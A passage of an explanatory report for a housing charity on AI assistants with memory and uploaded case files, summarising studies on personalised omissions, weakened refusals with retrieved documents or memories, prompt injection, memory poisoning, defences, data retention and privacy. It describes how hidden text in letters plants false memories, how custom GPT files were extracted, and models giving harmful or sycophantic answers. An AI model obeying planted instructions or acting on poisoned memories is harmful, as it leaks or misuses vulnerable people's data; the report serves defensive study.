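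Personalised answers can also omit useful options, which is harder to notice. Wang and colleagues combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice and listed the options that would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of the useful options with no personal context and 34.2% with a profile. The options it dropped varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health. A caseworker who asks what a 70-year-old tenant could do about her arrears might never hear of an option that the assistant would have suggested for a younger tenant. Everything in the answer could be correct, so the caseworker would have no reason to look for what was missing.

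### Refusals when documents are present

Models learn to refuse mostly from questions that come without documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether models still refuse when the software adds documents. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question.

Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B went from 0.3% to 9.2%. Dangerous information from Wikipedia doesn't explain most of that increase. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and when the researchers counted only the safe sets, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. GPT-4o went from 3.6% to 11.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.3% to 0.7%.

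The models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. One used a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS to produce advice on evading pursuit. The models also added dangerous knowledge from their own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that refusals don't carry over because summarising sources is too unlike the situations in safety training. Gemma-7B seemed unaffected because it was bad at the task, and it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

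*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the possible causes more carefully by asking five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered accurately.

| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
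|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Because accuracy doesn't measure harm, the researchers also used three safety programs to assess the answers, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The unsafe rates were lower than the accuracy figures. For every model, they were highest when the answer was in the documents, and they were lowest overall with random documents. With documents on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe. One Qwen answer included a statement that the documents didn't contain the information, followed by the information itself, drawn from the model's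 weights.

The low figures for random documents are less reassuring than they look, because many of the refusals were statements that the answer wasn't in the documents rather than objections to the request. Such refusals may disappear once someone uploads a file that contains the answer.

So An and colleagues' claim holds only in a weaker form. Retrieval can make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse, and for some models harmless documents are enough. But safe documents don't generally have this effect, and adding more text doesn't cause it by itself. In one study safe paragraphs made Llama-3-8B much worse, while in the other same-topic documents left the closely related Llama-3.1-8B no worse. One possible reason is that An and colleagues called a paragraph unsafe only if two programs agreed, so some paragraphs that helped with a harmful request may have passed as safe, whereas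 Indira Saravanan and Fraser deliberately left out the document with the answer.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of use. An and colleagues tested two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both are now well out of date. Neither study shows how today's ChatGPT or Claude would behave when given a folder of documents.

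What counts as "harmful" also depends on who is asking. An and colleagues counted unauthorised legal advice as a harm, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser left specialised advice out. A housing charity loads its handbook so that the assistant will answer legal questions. An and colleagues accept that such answers might not be violations when the documents are legal statutes.

### Memories that make a request look innocent

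Personal memories can weaken refusals by suggesting an innocent reason for a dangerous request. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) calls this intent legitimation. In the paper's example, an assistant has stored that a user enjoys hiking. When she makes a harmful request involving fire, the assistant treats it as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

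PS-Bench is a test built from everyday conversations about work, hobbies and plans. Five models received the same harmful requests, with no memories and with three memories retrieved by each of five memory systems. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of requests without memories and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them. The smallest relative increase was 15.8%, for GPT-4o-mini with the Mem0 memory system. The largest was 243.7%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LD-Agent, where the rate rose from 9.0% to 30.9%.

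When the researchers added conversations on a theme such as money trouble, depression or illness to the memories, harmful answers rose mainly for requests related to that theme. They also reworded requests as a particular user might naturally put them. Without memories, Qwen3-235B handled the reworded requests about as well as the originals, but with memories it gave harmful answers far more often. The biggest increase was for an invented user who had lost close family and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. This is worrying because harmful answers may also hurt such a user most.

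Guo and colleagues also found that, in the small model Qwen3-8B, adding memories moved the internal representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones. This supports their explanation, though only for one model.

Mem0, which stores fairly abstract notes, caused the smallest increase in harmful answers in four of the five models, while detailed memories of events tended to cause larger increases. But in Bensal and colleagues' tests of moral questions, Mem0's brief notes produced more sycophancy than the other two systems. A short note gives a model less material for inventing an innocent motive, but it also has less room to record the correction that followed a mistake. The best length for a note may depend on whether the builder is more concerned about harmful answers or sycophancy.

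PS-Bench's results on themes may not apply to the charity's files, which are full of debt, illness and distress. PS-Bench tested memories about the person making the request, and the charity's notes are mostly about its tenants. The benchmark wasn't designed to test whether a tenant's troubles would make a caseworker's risky request look legitimate.

### When personal context makes advice safer

Withholding personal context from an assistant can also make its advice dangerous. Changing a shared password is sensible for most people, but it could put someone with a violent partner at risk. *HelpBench* (2026) tested models' advice on privacy, safety and security, and found potentially problematic or harmful content in one in ten answers, often because the model hadn't accounted for the user's circumstances.

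*Safe for Whom?* (2025) measured how much safer a model's advice becomes when the model is told more about the user. Graders who knew the user's circumstances scored health and financial advice from Claude Sonnet 4 on a seven-point safety scale. For highly vulnerable users, adding personal details to the question raised the score from 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point lower than the score from graders who knew nothing about the user. Users with few vulnerabilities had less to gain, since their health advice already scored around 5.

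*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies the same idea to real conversations from four countries in the Global South. It scores each answer twice, first on its own and then in light of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, because advice that is safe for one person can be dangerous for another.

Memories can also make answers more accurate. Bensal and colleagues found that a user's correct stored belief led models to fix their answers to 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had previously got wrong, and 38% to 43% of the science questions. The models deferred to users whether they were right or wrong, so the effect on accuracy depended on the user. For an organisation whose staff know their subject, this deference could well do more good than harm.

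### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to have the model consider, before it answers, whether it needs the personal information. Wang and colleagues tried this on five models that had both a profile and memories. Guo and colleagues used a related method: software looks for memories that might excuse a harmful request and adds a reminder not to use them that way. The table gives examples from both studies.

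| Test | No personal context | With personal context | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details, Claude Haiku 4.5 (higher is better) | 100 | 15.6 | 91.0 |
| Including useful options, GPT-5.4-mini (higher is better) | 86.5 | 39.1 | 45.4 |
| Resisting sycophancy, GPT-5.4-mini (higher is better) | 99.5 | 20.3 | 48.0 |
| Harmful requests answered, GPT-4o-mini with MemOS (lower is better) | 23.1% | 28.7% | 19.6% |

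Reflection nearly eliminated irrelevant details but did much less for missing options. A needless mention of someone's age is easy to spot and remove, but it is harder to notice that an option was left out because of the person's age.

Guo and colleagues' reminder reduced harmful answers by about 27% on average across three memory systems. Scores on a test of recalling facts about the user changed by less than 2% with MemOS and MemU but fell by 18.6% with the third system, A-Mem. With MemOS and MemU, the model gave fewer harmful answers than it had with no memories, so the reminder may simply make it more cautious. The recall test doesn't measure whether the model becomes too cautious. For example, a caseworker might have good reason to ask how landlords illegally force tenants out, and a refusal wouldn't help her.

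Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval and found a similar trade-off. The strongest improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but lowered scores for using memories properly by up to 8.5%. Gentler methods lowered the proper-use scores only slightly but improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

Bensal and colleagues instead changed the notes, either by including the assistant's side of the conversation or by summarising the whole exchange rather than extracting snippets from the user's messages. Both changes reduced sycophancy substantially, and the modified system recalled facts at least as well as existing systems. Where a product lets people edit its notes, the charity could do something similar by hand. For example, it could replace "The caseworker thinks a landlord can change the locks after two months" with "A landlord can't change the locks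 because of arrears; the caseworker had this wrong in March."

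## Files that carry hidden instructions

Some of the text that reaches an assistant comes from people who want to change its answers. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in a document or web page as an instruction, although its user never gave it. For example, a letter in a tenant's file might include a sentence meant for the software rather than the caseworker, and the model might act on it. Memory poisoning causes an assistant to store a false or hostile memory that affects later sessions.

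### Why a model confuses reading with obeying

OpenAI's ranking of instructions puts documents at the bottom, but the model learned this ranking in training, and the software doesn't enforce it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain that a model receives everything as one flat sequence of tokens. It processes the handbook, the letter and the caseworker's question in the same way, with no structural difference between instructions and data. Developers can put labels around a document, but those labels are also tokens in the sequence.

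A simple rule, such as ignoring every command in a document, wouldn't work either, because the charity wants the model to follow "phone the duty solicitor" when it comes from the handbook and to ignore a similar sentence in a stranger's letter. The difference is who wrote the sentence and what the charity has authorised, and the wording may not show either of these.

A hidden instruction usually stops working when an ordinary chat ends, but if the assistant saves it to memory, one successful attack can affect later chats too. By the next session the letter is no longer in the context, so the user sees nothing suspicious. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that software often puts memories among the standing instructions, which models learn to trust more than documents. A stranger's sentence can thus go from being among the least trusted text to being among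 the most trusted. Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, mostly as proofs of concept for flaws that the companies then patched.

### Three conditions for harm

A poisoned memory does harm only if the assistant writes it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. These are the three steps in the memory equations given earlier.

Suppose the chance that the false memory is written to the store is 0.8, the chance that a later question retrieves the stored memory is 0.9, and the chance that the retrieved memory changes the answer is 0.5. The chance of harm in that later session is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. If a defence cuts the chance of writing to 0.1, the chance of harm falls to 0.045.

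But the assistant writes the memory once and may retrieve it many times. If the tenant's case comes up in three later sessions, and each has an independent 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 chance of producing a harmful answer once the memory is stored, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 0.8 × (1 − 0.55³), or about 0.67.

### The sleeper-memory study

Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three stages in *Hidden in Memory*, published in May 2026. They made 700 pairs, each with a realistic document, such as a news article or legal filing, and a false memory about the user that an attacker might want to plant. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200 it concerned actions, such as what an agent should do with files. The researchers used a search program to develop attack text that would work with many documents and memories.

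GPT-5.5 wrote the false memory in 99.8% of the preference and belief cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2% of them, but in only 15 of the 200 action cases. (The paper's results give the rate as 6.5%, which would be 13 cases.) In action cases where a model stored nothing, Sonnet explicitly refused 61% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5, which nearly always ignored the hidden text without mentioning it. A user who gets no warning may well upload the same document elsewhere.

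For the later stages, the researchers tested 400 of the false memories in new sessions without the document. When the question was related to the memory, GPT-5.5 retrieved a preference or belief 92% of the time and used it 54% of the time when it was in the context. Multiplying these two rates by the earlier 99.8% gives about 50%, so the 99.8% figure greatly overstates how often an attack changes an answer. When the question was unrelated, GPT-5.5 never used the memory.

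The stage-by-stage and end-to-end rates differ most for Sonnet. Only 15 of 200 attempts to make it write a false memory succeeded, which would have been too few cases to measure the later stages, so the researchers planted the memories themselves for every model. Once a false memory about actions was in its context, Sonnet acted on it in 60% of related tasks. The end-to-end rates count every failed write as a failed attack. For related action tasks, these rates ranged from 3% to 66% across the six models, and multiplying Sonnet's three stage rates gives about 4%.

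Sonnet's protection against these attacks therefore applies mostly when a memory is being written. If a false memory gets in some other way, perhaps because a colleague saves it in good faith, Sonnet will probably act on it when the subject comes up.

The researchers also tried some attacks on the companies' own websites, where 24 of 25 worked on Claude and 24 of 25 on ChatGPT. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

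### How memory design changes the outcome

Changing the memory software can make the same model much easier or harder to attack. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate program save memories without seeing the document, GPT-5.5's rate for preferences and beliefs fell from 99.8% to 75%. The attack then had to affect the assistant's answer before anything could reach the memory store. In a smaller test of different models for that separate program, the average rate was 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

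Dash and colleagues compared two personal agents running the same model, OpenClaw and Hermes, on MPBench, a set of 3,240 attacks. Hermes wrote a false memory in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. Those memories affected a later session in 64.70% of cases for Hermes and 17.40% for OpenClaw. Combining the two stages for each type of attack gives an average overall success rate of roughly 43% against Hermes and 5% against OpenClaw.

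The researchers trace the gap to two design choices. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session. The version of OpenClaw they tested looked up memories only when the agent called a search tool. OpenClaw can also load MEMORY.md in the owner's private sessions, so not every installation will have this advantage. The features that made Hermes vulnerable also help an agent on long tasks, so an owner who switches them off loses that help.

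*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems over 155 task sequences of up to 60 sessions each. An attacker's text appeared once, in something the agent read during an early session. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna under a basic attack, in sequences where all the tasks were of one kind, such as banking or travel.

| Memory system | False instruction written | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed in later tasks | Sequences with any later effect |
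|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so a test of storage alone would have found no difference between them. Graphiti did well because its retrieval returned short facts about how things are related and often left out the stored instruction. Attacks tuned to each system did more damage, and under these attacks the agent using Letta followed the instruction in 46.3% of later tasks.

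Hidden instructions worked less often when the memory already held a long harmless history. With about 50 ordinary conversations in memory and more varied tasks, the agent followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But *Trojan Hippo Bench* found no steady decline in attack success as the memory aged. Attacks still worked after 100 harmless sessions because the hidden instruction was about a subject such as tax or health and took effect when the user raised it. An old memory can therefore stay harmless for months until the user asks a question that closely matches it.

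*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 288 cases covering harm to the user, to the owner of a project and to outsiders. In one, an agent writes an expense summary that looks correct but names the wrong company as the recipient of a payment. When the agent had kept a rule from an outside document, that rule changed a later decision 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the agent and model. In 55.71% of these cases, on average, the agent also completed the task and nothing in its work looked wrong. Decisions affecting outsiders were among the most vulnerable, which matters for a charity whose tenants never see the assistant.

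These rates are high partly because the test involved asking agents to adopt a workflow convention, and repeating the request if they didn't at first. They also leave out cases where the agent never saved the rule. Wang and colleagues found that OpenClaw followed saved rules more often than Claude Code did, by 12.5 to 17 percentage points, while changing the model made a difference of only 1 to 3 points. But Claude Code had saved the rules more often. Across all attempts, changing the agent made a difference of 5 to 8 points, and so did changing the model. The researchers warn against attributing the results to memory alone, since the agents kept other files between sessions.

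### Screening a stranger's letter

Suppose the charity receives a letter, apparently from a landlord's new agent. It falsely says that the tenant has agreed to move out at the end of the month, and a caseworker adds it to the shared case notes. The letter may also contain hidden text aimed at the assistant, but the false statement could do harm by itself.

Software that screens documents for suspicious instructions may catch the hidden text. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors. The best caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs of an instruction, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information.

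False statements that contain no instructions are even harder to detect. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added such statements to the memory of Aegis, a system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. They made up only 1.2% of the stored memories, but accuracy on questions about the user's history fell from 85% to 30%. The screening software, which caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, refused none of the 360 false memories. A better detector probably wouldn't solve this. For example, nothing in a letter's wording shows whether a tenant agreed to leave, so someone has to ask her.

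### Recording where a memory came from

If the assistant stores "tenant leaving at end of month", it should also store that the claim came from an unverified letter. Summaries can easily drop that detail. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes using the platform's own records, rather than a memory's wording, to decide how far to trust the memory.

A system that can identify a memory's source still needs a rule for using that information. Aegis ranked memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. At the original setting, a trusted source could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false memories were worded like the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, so including trustworthiness in the ranking made no detectable difference. Giving more weight to the source raised accuracy from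 32% to 70% in a test where most outside text was harmless. But when the correct answers came from outside text, the system retrieved none of the relevant memories for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The charity would have that problem because its case files consist largely of notices, court letters and emails from outside, and an assistant that avoided them all would be useless. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for outside memories instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built this. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that outside information should gain authority only when at least two independent trusted sources support it, or when the user approves the specific action. The tenant's own word and a call to the landlord, on a number already in the file, would count as two independent sources, but two copies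 of the same letter wouldn't.

### Asking before saving

An assistant could ask the caseworker before it stores anything from a document. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a weak version of this by marking documents as untrusted and instructing the model not to save anything from them unless the user directly confirmed it. GPT-5.5's rate of saving preferences and beliefs from documents fell from 99.8% to 4.6%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 99.4% to 69.6%, and an attack adapted to the defence raised it to 84%. The defence still depended on the model following the instruction, so it would be safer for the software to block the save until the user presses a button.

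The question also has to be specific. One type of attack in MPBench exploits a user's routine "yes" to something else, and it wrote a false memory in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 76% on Hermes. A useful question would show the exact note and name the letter it came from. Reading it would also take the caseworker's time, and someone who gets twenty such questions a day may stop reading them.

### Limiting what the agent may do

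Software can also restrict an agent once it has read outside text. Das and colleagues tested four defences on a simulated email assistant. The attacker's email planted an instruction to send the attacker the user's private details when a sensitive subject came up. These results are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with memories stored as searchable passages, and the task scores are averages over seven kinds of ordinary work.

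| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | None |
| Store only what the user types | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's own suggestions |
| Store nothing after reading the inbox | 5% | 71% | Remembering anything from those sessions |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Spread over several tasks |
| Label memories and block sending | 0% | 71% | Reading email and then replying |

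In the last defence, which comes with a proof, the software labels a session as tainted once the agent reads outside text or retrieves a tainted memory. The label stays until the session ends, and anything the agent stores in a tainted session gets the same label. A tainted session can't send anything. The attacker's instruction came from an email, so the memory containing it is tainted, and any session that retrieves that memory can't send anything either. The proof assumes that the software never loses a label.

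If the charity's assistant can send email, this rule would stop the stranger's letter from making it leak a tenant's details. The caseworker would have to send replies herself, but that extra work seems reasonable when the files describe people's debts and illnesses. The rule wouldn't correct false information in the notes, so the assistant could still wrongly tell her that the tenant has agreed to leave.

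Defences can also do harm when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences on ordinary conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy, with 0% to 4.5% more tokens. However, one of them, a filter that judged each memory as the assistant retrieved it, withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A reviewer judged only 2 of 50 sampled removals justified. Even if average accuracy holds, the memory withheld from a particular tenant could be the date of her hearing. A check on where text came from never blocked anything in this test, because the software treated every message as the user's own. It would block a lot in an office that handles many letters from other people.

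### Review and reset

If the charity discovers that the letter was false, deleting it isn't enough, because the assistant may have stored the claim separately and repeated it in later notes. Yang and colleagues found that with A-MEM, about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the attacker's instruction retrieved at least one copy that the system had written after the original. The manager therefore needs to check everything the assistant has stored since the letter arrived, including any answers that caseworkers saved as sources.

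Dated backups make this easier. The manager can restore the notes from the day before the letter and add the genuine later entries back by hand. A ChatGPT project is harder to clean, because the manager can't see everything it has retained. The safest reset is a new project with the handbook and only the case files someone has checked, which could be a lot of work after ten years of case notes.

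## Who can see, keep and train on the documents

The case notes also put the tenants at risk. They told a caseworker about their debts and illnesses, and none of them agreed to an upload. Whether the notes are "private" in the assistant is really four questions: who can open them now, how long anyone keeps them, whether a developer trains future models on them, and whether the assistant may repeat them to somebody else. The answers often differ. A company that never trains on the notes may still keep them for years, and an assistant that deletes the notes the same day can still mention a tenant's depression in a letter to her landlord.

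### Who can open a file

OpenAI intended that only the builder of a custom GPT could download its knowledge files. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether other people could download them too. They used the public descriptions of 651,022 GPTs, collected in July 2024, and found that 154,870 (23.79%) had knowledge files, with an average of four each. They then picked 450 of these GPTs at random and tried to download the original files as ordinary users. They succeeded with 284 of the 296 GPTs that had Code Interpreter, a tool for writing and running programs, switched on, and with none of the 154 that had it switched off.

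A permission check stopped ordinary users from downloading a stored file directly, but they could get around it with the code tool. Some text also leaked without the tool. In a separate test of 1,466 GPTs, OpenAI's servers sent the full text of 55.3% of the knowledge files to the user's browser, even when the user's message was blank. The page didn't display this text, but anyone who inspected the traffic could read it.

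Six of the GPTs that resisted the download did so because their builders had written instructions against revealing files. Shen and colleagues tried three such instructions on test GPTs. One blocked every download when it was the GPT's only instruction, but none when combined with any of three ordinary sets of instructions. The most explicit instruction did better, but in one combination a quarter of the files could still be downloaded. As with OpenClaw's notes on tools, an instruction is a poor substitute for a permission check. Asking a GPT to list its files was also an unreliable way to find out what it held, because some GPTs listed only a few and others invented files.

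OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report, but the paper doesn't mention a fix. The flaw will matter less once custom GPTs are retired. However, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps a GPT's knowledge files until someone deletes the GPT, so a builder who has moved to a plugin should delete the old GPT herself.

The charity's assistant isn't public, so strangers can't test it like this. But more people may be able to read its chats than the caseworkers realise. In ChatGPT Business, an administrator doesn't automatically get access to members' private conversations. In some Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorised administrators can obtain conversation records through a compliance system, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may also send the app relevant parts of the conversation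 and, if memory is on, relevant memories. A remark about a tenant's health could therefore reach a company that the charity uses only for its calendar, and that company would handle it under its own terms.

### How long companies keep it

When a user deletes a chat, ChatGPT removes it from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats it has already separated from the user's identity.

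Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also allows itself 30 days, but its *How long do you store my data?* lists several longer periods for personal accounts. If a user lets Anthropic train on her chats, it may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, it can keep the chat for two years and the systems' scores for seven years. Pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button lets Anthropic store data from the conversation for five years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for business customers' flagged chats and feedback. A caseworker's question about how landlords illegally force tenants out might trigger such a flag.

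Under its privacy notice of March 2025, Google kept chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them, because it stored those copies separately from the user's account. The longest default is six years and applies to agents. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic stores transcripts of agent sessions run on employees' own computers for that long if the organisation uses its Compliance API, which provides records of staff activity, and hasn't set a shorter period.

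Some business customers have zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models and began keeping both for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one works. Software that discards each request after checking it can't detect this pattern. By default no employee could read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers could open it through a controlled process that logged every access.

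*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that many customers in regulated industries couldn't accept Anthropic's data retention requirement, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system that searches for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic announced a similar system on 1 September and restored zero data retention for eligible customers until the system was ready (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*).

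In both systems the text can still be stored, usually in a cloud account that the customer controls, so "zero" describes only what the developer holds. Willing suggests that buyers also ask about logs, metadata and safety signals. A small charity on an ordinary business plan probably won't qualify for these arrangements, and the standard retention periods would then apply.

### When a court or a buyer wants the chats

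A court can also override a company's schedule for deleting chats. For several months in 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case required OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order didn't allow OpenAI to use the chats in any new way, and OpenAI told business customers that its policy of not training on their data by default hadn't changed.

Bankruptcy can change who holds users' chats. Character.AI, an AI companion service, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Forty-two state attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed the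 court's approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), says the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

If the court approves the sale, the conversations of adults who confided in one of these companions could pass to a company they never chose. Deleting a chat before a sale offers some protection, provided the company's deletion period has run out. An organisation can do more by insisting on a contract that requires the developer to return or delete the organisation's files when the service ends. European law already requires such a term when one organisation processes personal data for another. The charity would still benefit from keeping its own copy of the case notes, since a failing company may shut down its service at short notice.

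### Training on chats and on mailboxes

Whether a developer trains on a chat depends largely on the type of account. If a caseworker pastes a tenant's letter into her personal ChatGPT account instead of her office one, different rules apply to the letter.

OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026. It tries to reduce the personal information in the data before training. Anthropic asks users to choose whether to allow training, and existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. According to Google's privacy notice, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Google may train on chats and shared files, with help from human reviewers, while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Turning it off stops training on future chats unless the user sends feedback, but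 Google still uses human reviewers to protect its users and the public.

Meta told Europeans in April 2025 that it would train on their public posts and their questions to Meta AI unless they objected. That December, in many countries, it also began using people's chats with the assistant to choose which content and ads to show them. Someone who worries only about training might overlook this use.

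Business terms are stricter. OpenAI repeated on 8 January 2026 that it doesn't train on business data by default, and Anthropic says it has never trained on such data without explicit permission. Google has long promised Workspace customers that it won't use their content to train generative models outside their own organisation without permission. In its Workspace privacy guide, updated on 6 October 2026, Google says generative AI doesn't change its existing commitments.

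OpenAI doesn't train its general models on data taken directly from a connected mailbox, but it can train on anything from the mailbox that ChatGPT includes in a response. Suppose a caseworker has linked Gmail to her personal ChatGPT account, left training on, and asks what a tenant wrote about Thursday's hearing. If the reply quotes the tenant as saying that she is too ill to attend, OpenAI can train on that sentence, though not on the original email. It can also train on text that the caseworker pastes or uploads herself. Turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting excludes both the quoted text and the text she supplies.

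The exception matters because an assistant is most likely to quote the part of an email that somebody needed. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* similarly excludes raw content from connected services from training, but warns that text "directly copied into your conversation" may be included. That clearly covers text a user pastes, but it is less clear whether it covers passages that Claude quotes. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* is blunter, advising people not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want used for training.

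| Company | Chats and files, personal account | Connected mailbox, personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train unless the user opts out | Not directly, but may train on text that is pasted, uploaded, sent as feedback or quoted in a reply | No training by default |
| Anthropic | Trains if the user allows it, and may train safety models on flagged chats | Raw content excluded, but text copied into a chat may be included | No training without explicit permission |
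| Google | May train while Keep Activity is on | May train on personalised chats after reducing personal information | No training outside the organisation without permission |

### When an assistant passes something on

Suppose a tenant tells her caseworker that she has depression, so that the caseworker can ask the court for more time. It seems fine for the caseworker to tell the duty solicitor, although the information then leaves the charity. But if the assistant mentioned her depression in a letter to the landlord, the tenant would rightly feel betrayed.

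The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms under which someone shared it, not that it stays secret. To judge a flow, one asks who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on. In this example only the recipient and the terms differ. The solicitor receives the diagnosis in confidence to help the tenant, while the landlord could use it against her.

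By this standard, uploading the case notes isn't necessarily wrong. Most charities already store their records on some company's servers, which would hardly surprise tenants. A developer that holds the notes under contract and uses them only to answer the caseworkers has much the same role. Training a public model on the notes would give them a purpose and an audience that no tenant had in mind. The harder cases concern access within the charity. A caseworker whose cousin is a tenant may have agreed not to read his file, but if the file is in a shared project, the assistant will probably answer her questions about it. The charity would need to keep that file in a separate project that she can't access.

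PrivacyLens, a 2024 test of agents against such norms, compares what a model judges acceptable to share with what it shares when carrying out a task. GPT-4 disclosed sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between judgement and action still matters, because asking an assistant whether it would reveal a diagnosis doesn't establish whether it will do so when writing a letter.

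Newer tests cover agents with memory. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) surveys work up to 10 November. One test it describes, MEXTRA, extracts private conversations from an agent's memory using prompts alone. In another, SPORE, secrets that an agent stored in one session end up in its requests to outside tools in later ones. AntiSkillBench measures how far skills that software has distilled from one person's history reveal private content or let someone impersonate that person. Each test covers one point at which information escapes, and Lin and colleagues note that the tests do not show how a private fact spreads through the whole system.

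An AI agent can also reveal a fact without stating it. In Lin and colleagues' main example, a scheduling assistant remembers a medical restriction and uses it to choose an appointment. The booking service receives only the time. But if the charity's assistant turned down every Tuesday and Friday afternoon for one tenant, a landlord's agent who knew the hours of the local dialysis clinic might guess why. A filter that searches outgoing messages for medical words wouldn't catch this.

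Some researchers want agents to learn from their users which information is acceptable to share. Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026) object in *Puda* that language models judge probabilistically, so some mistakes are unavoidable. People who care about privacy also sometimes disclose sensitive things by accident, and an agent that learns from them may learn to disclose them too. The charity could draft letters to landlords in a project that contains no medical information, so that it doesn't have to rely on the assistant's discretion.

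### Deleting one tenant's details

Suppose a tenant whose case closed years ago asks the charity to erase her details. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her that right in several situations, such as when the charity no longer needs the information or had no lawful basis for using it. The UK kept nearly the same right after leaving the EU. The charity normally has a month to respond, and may keep what it needs to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim.

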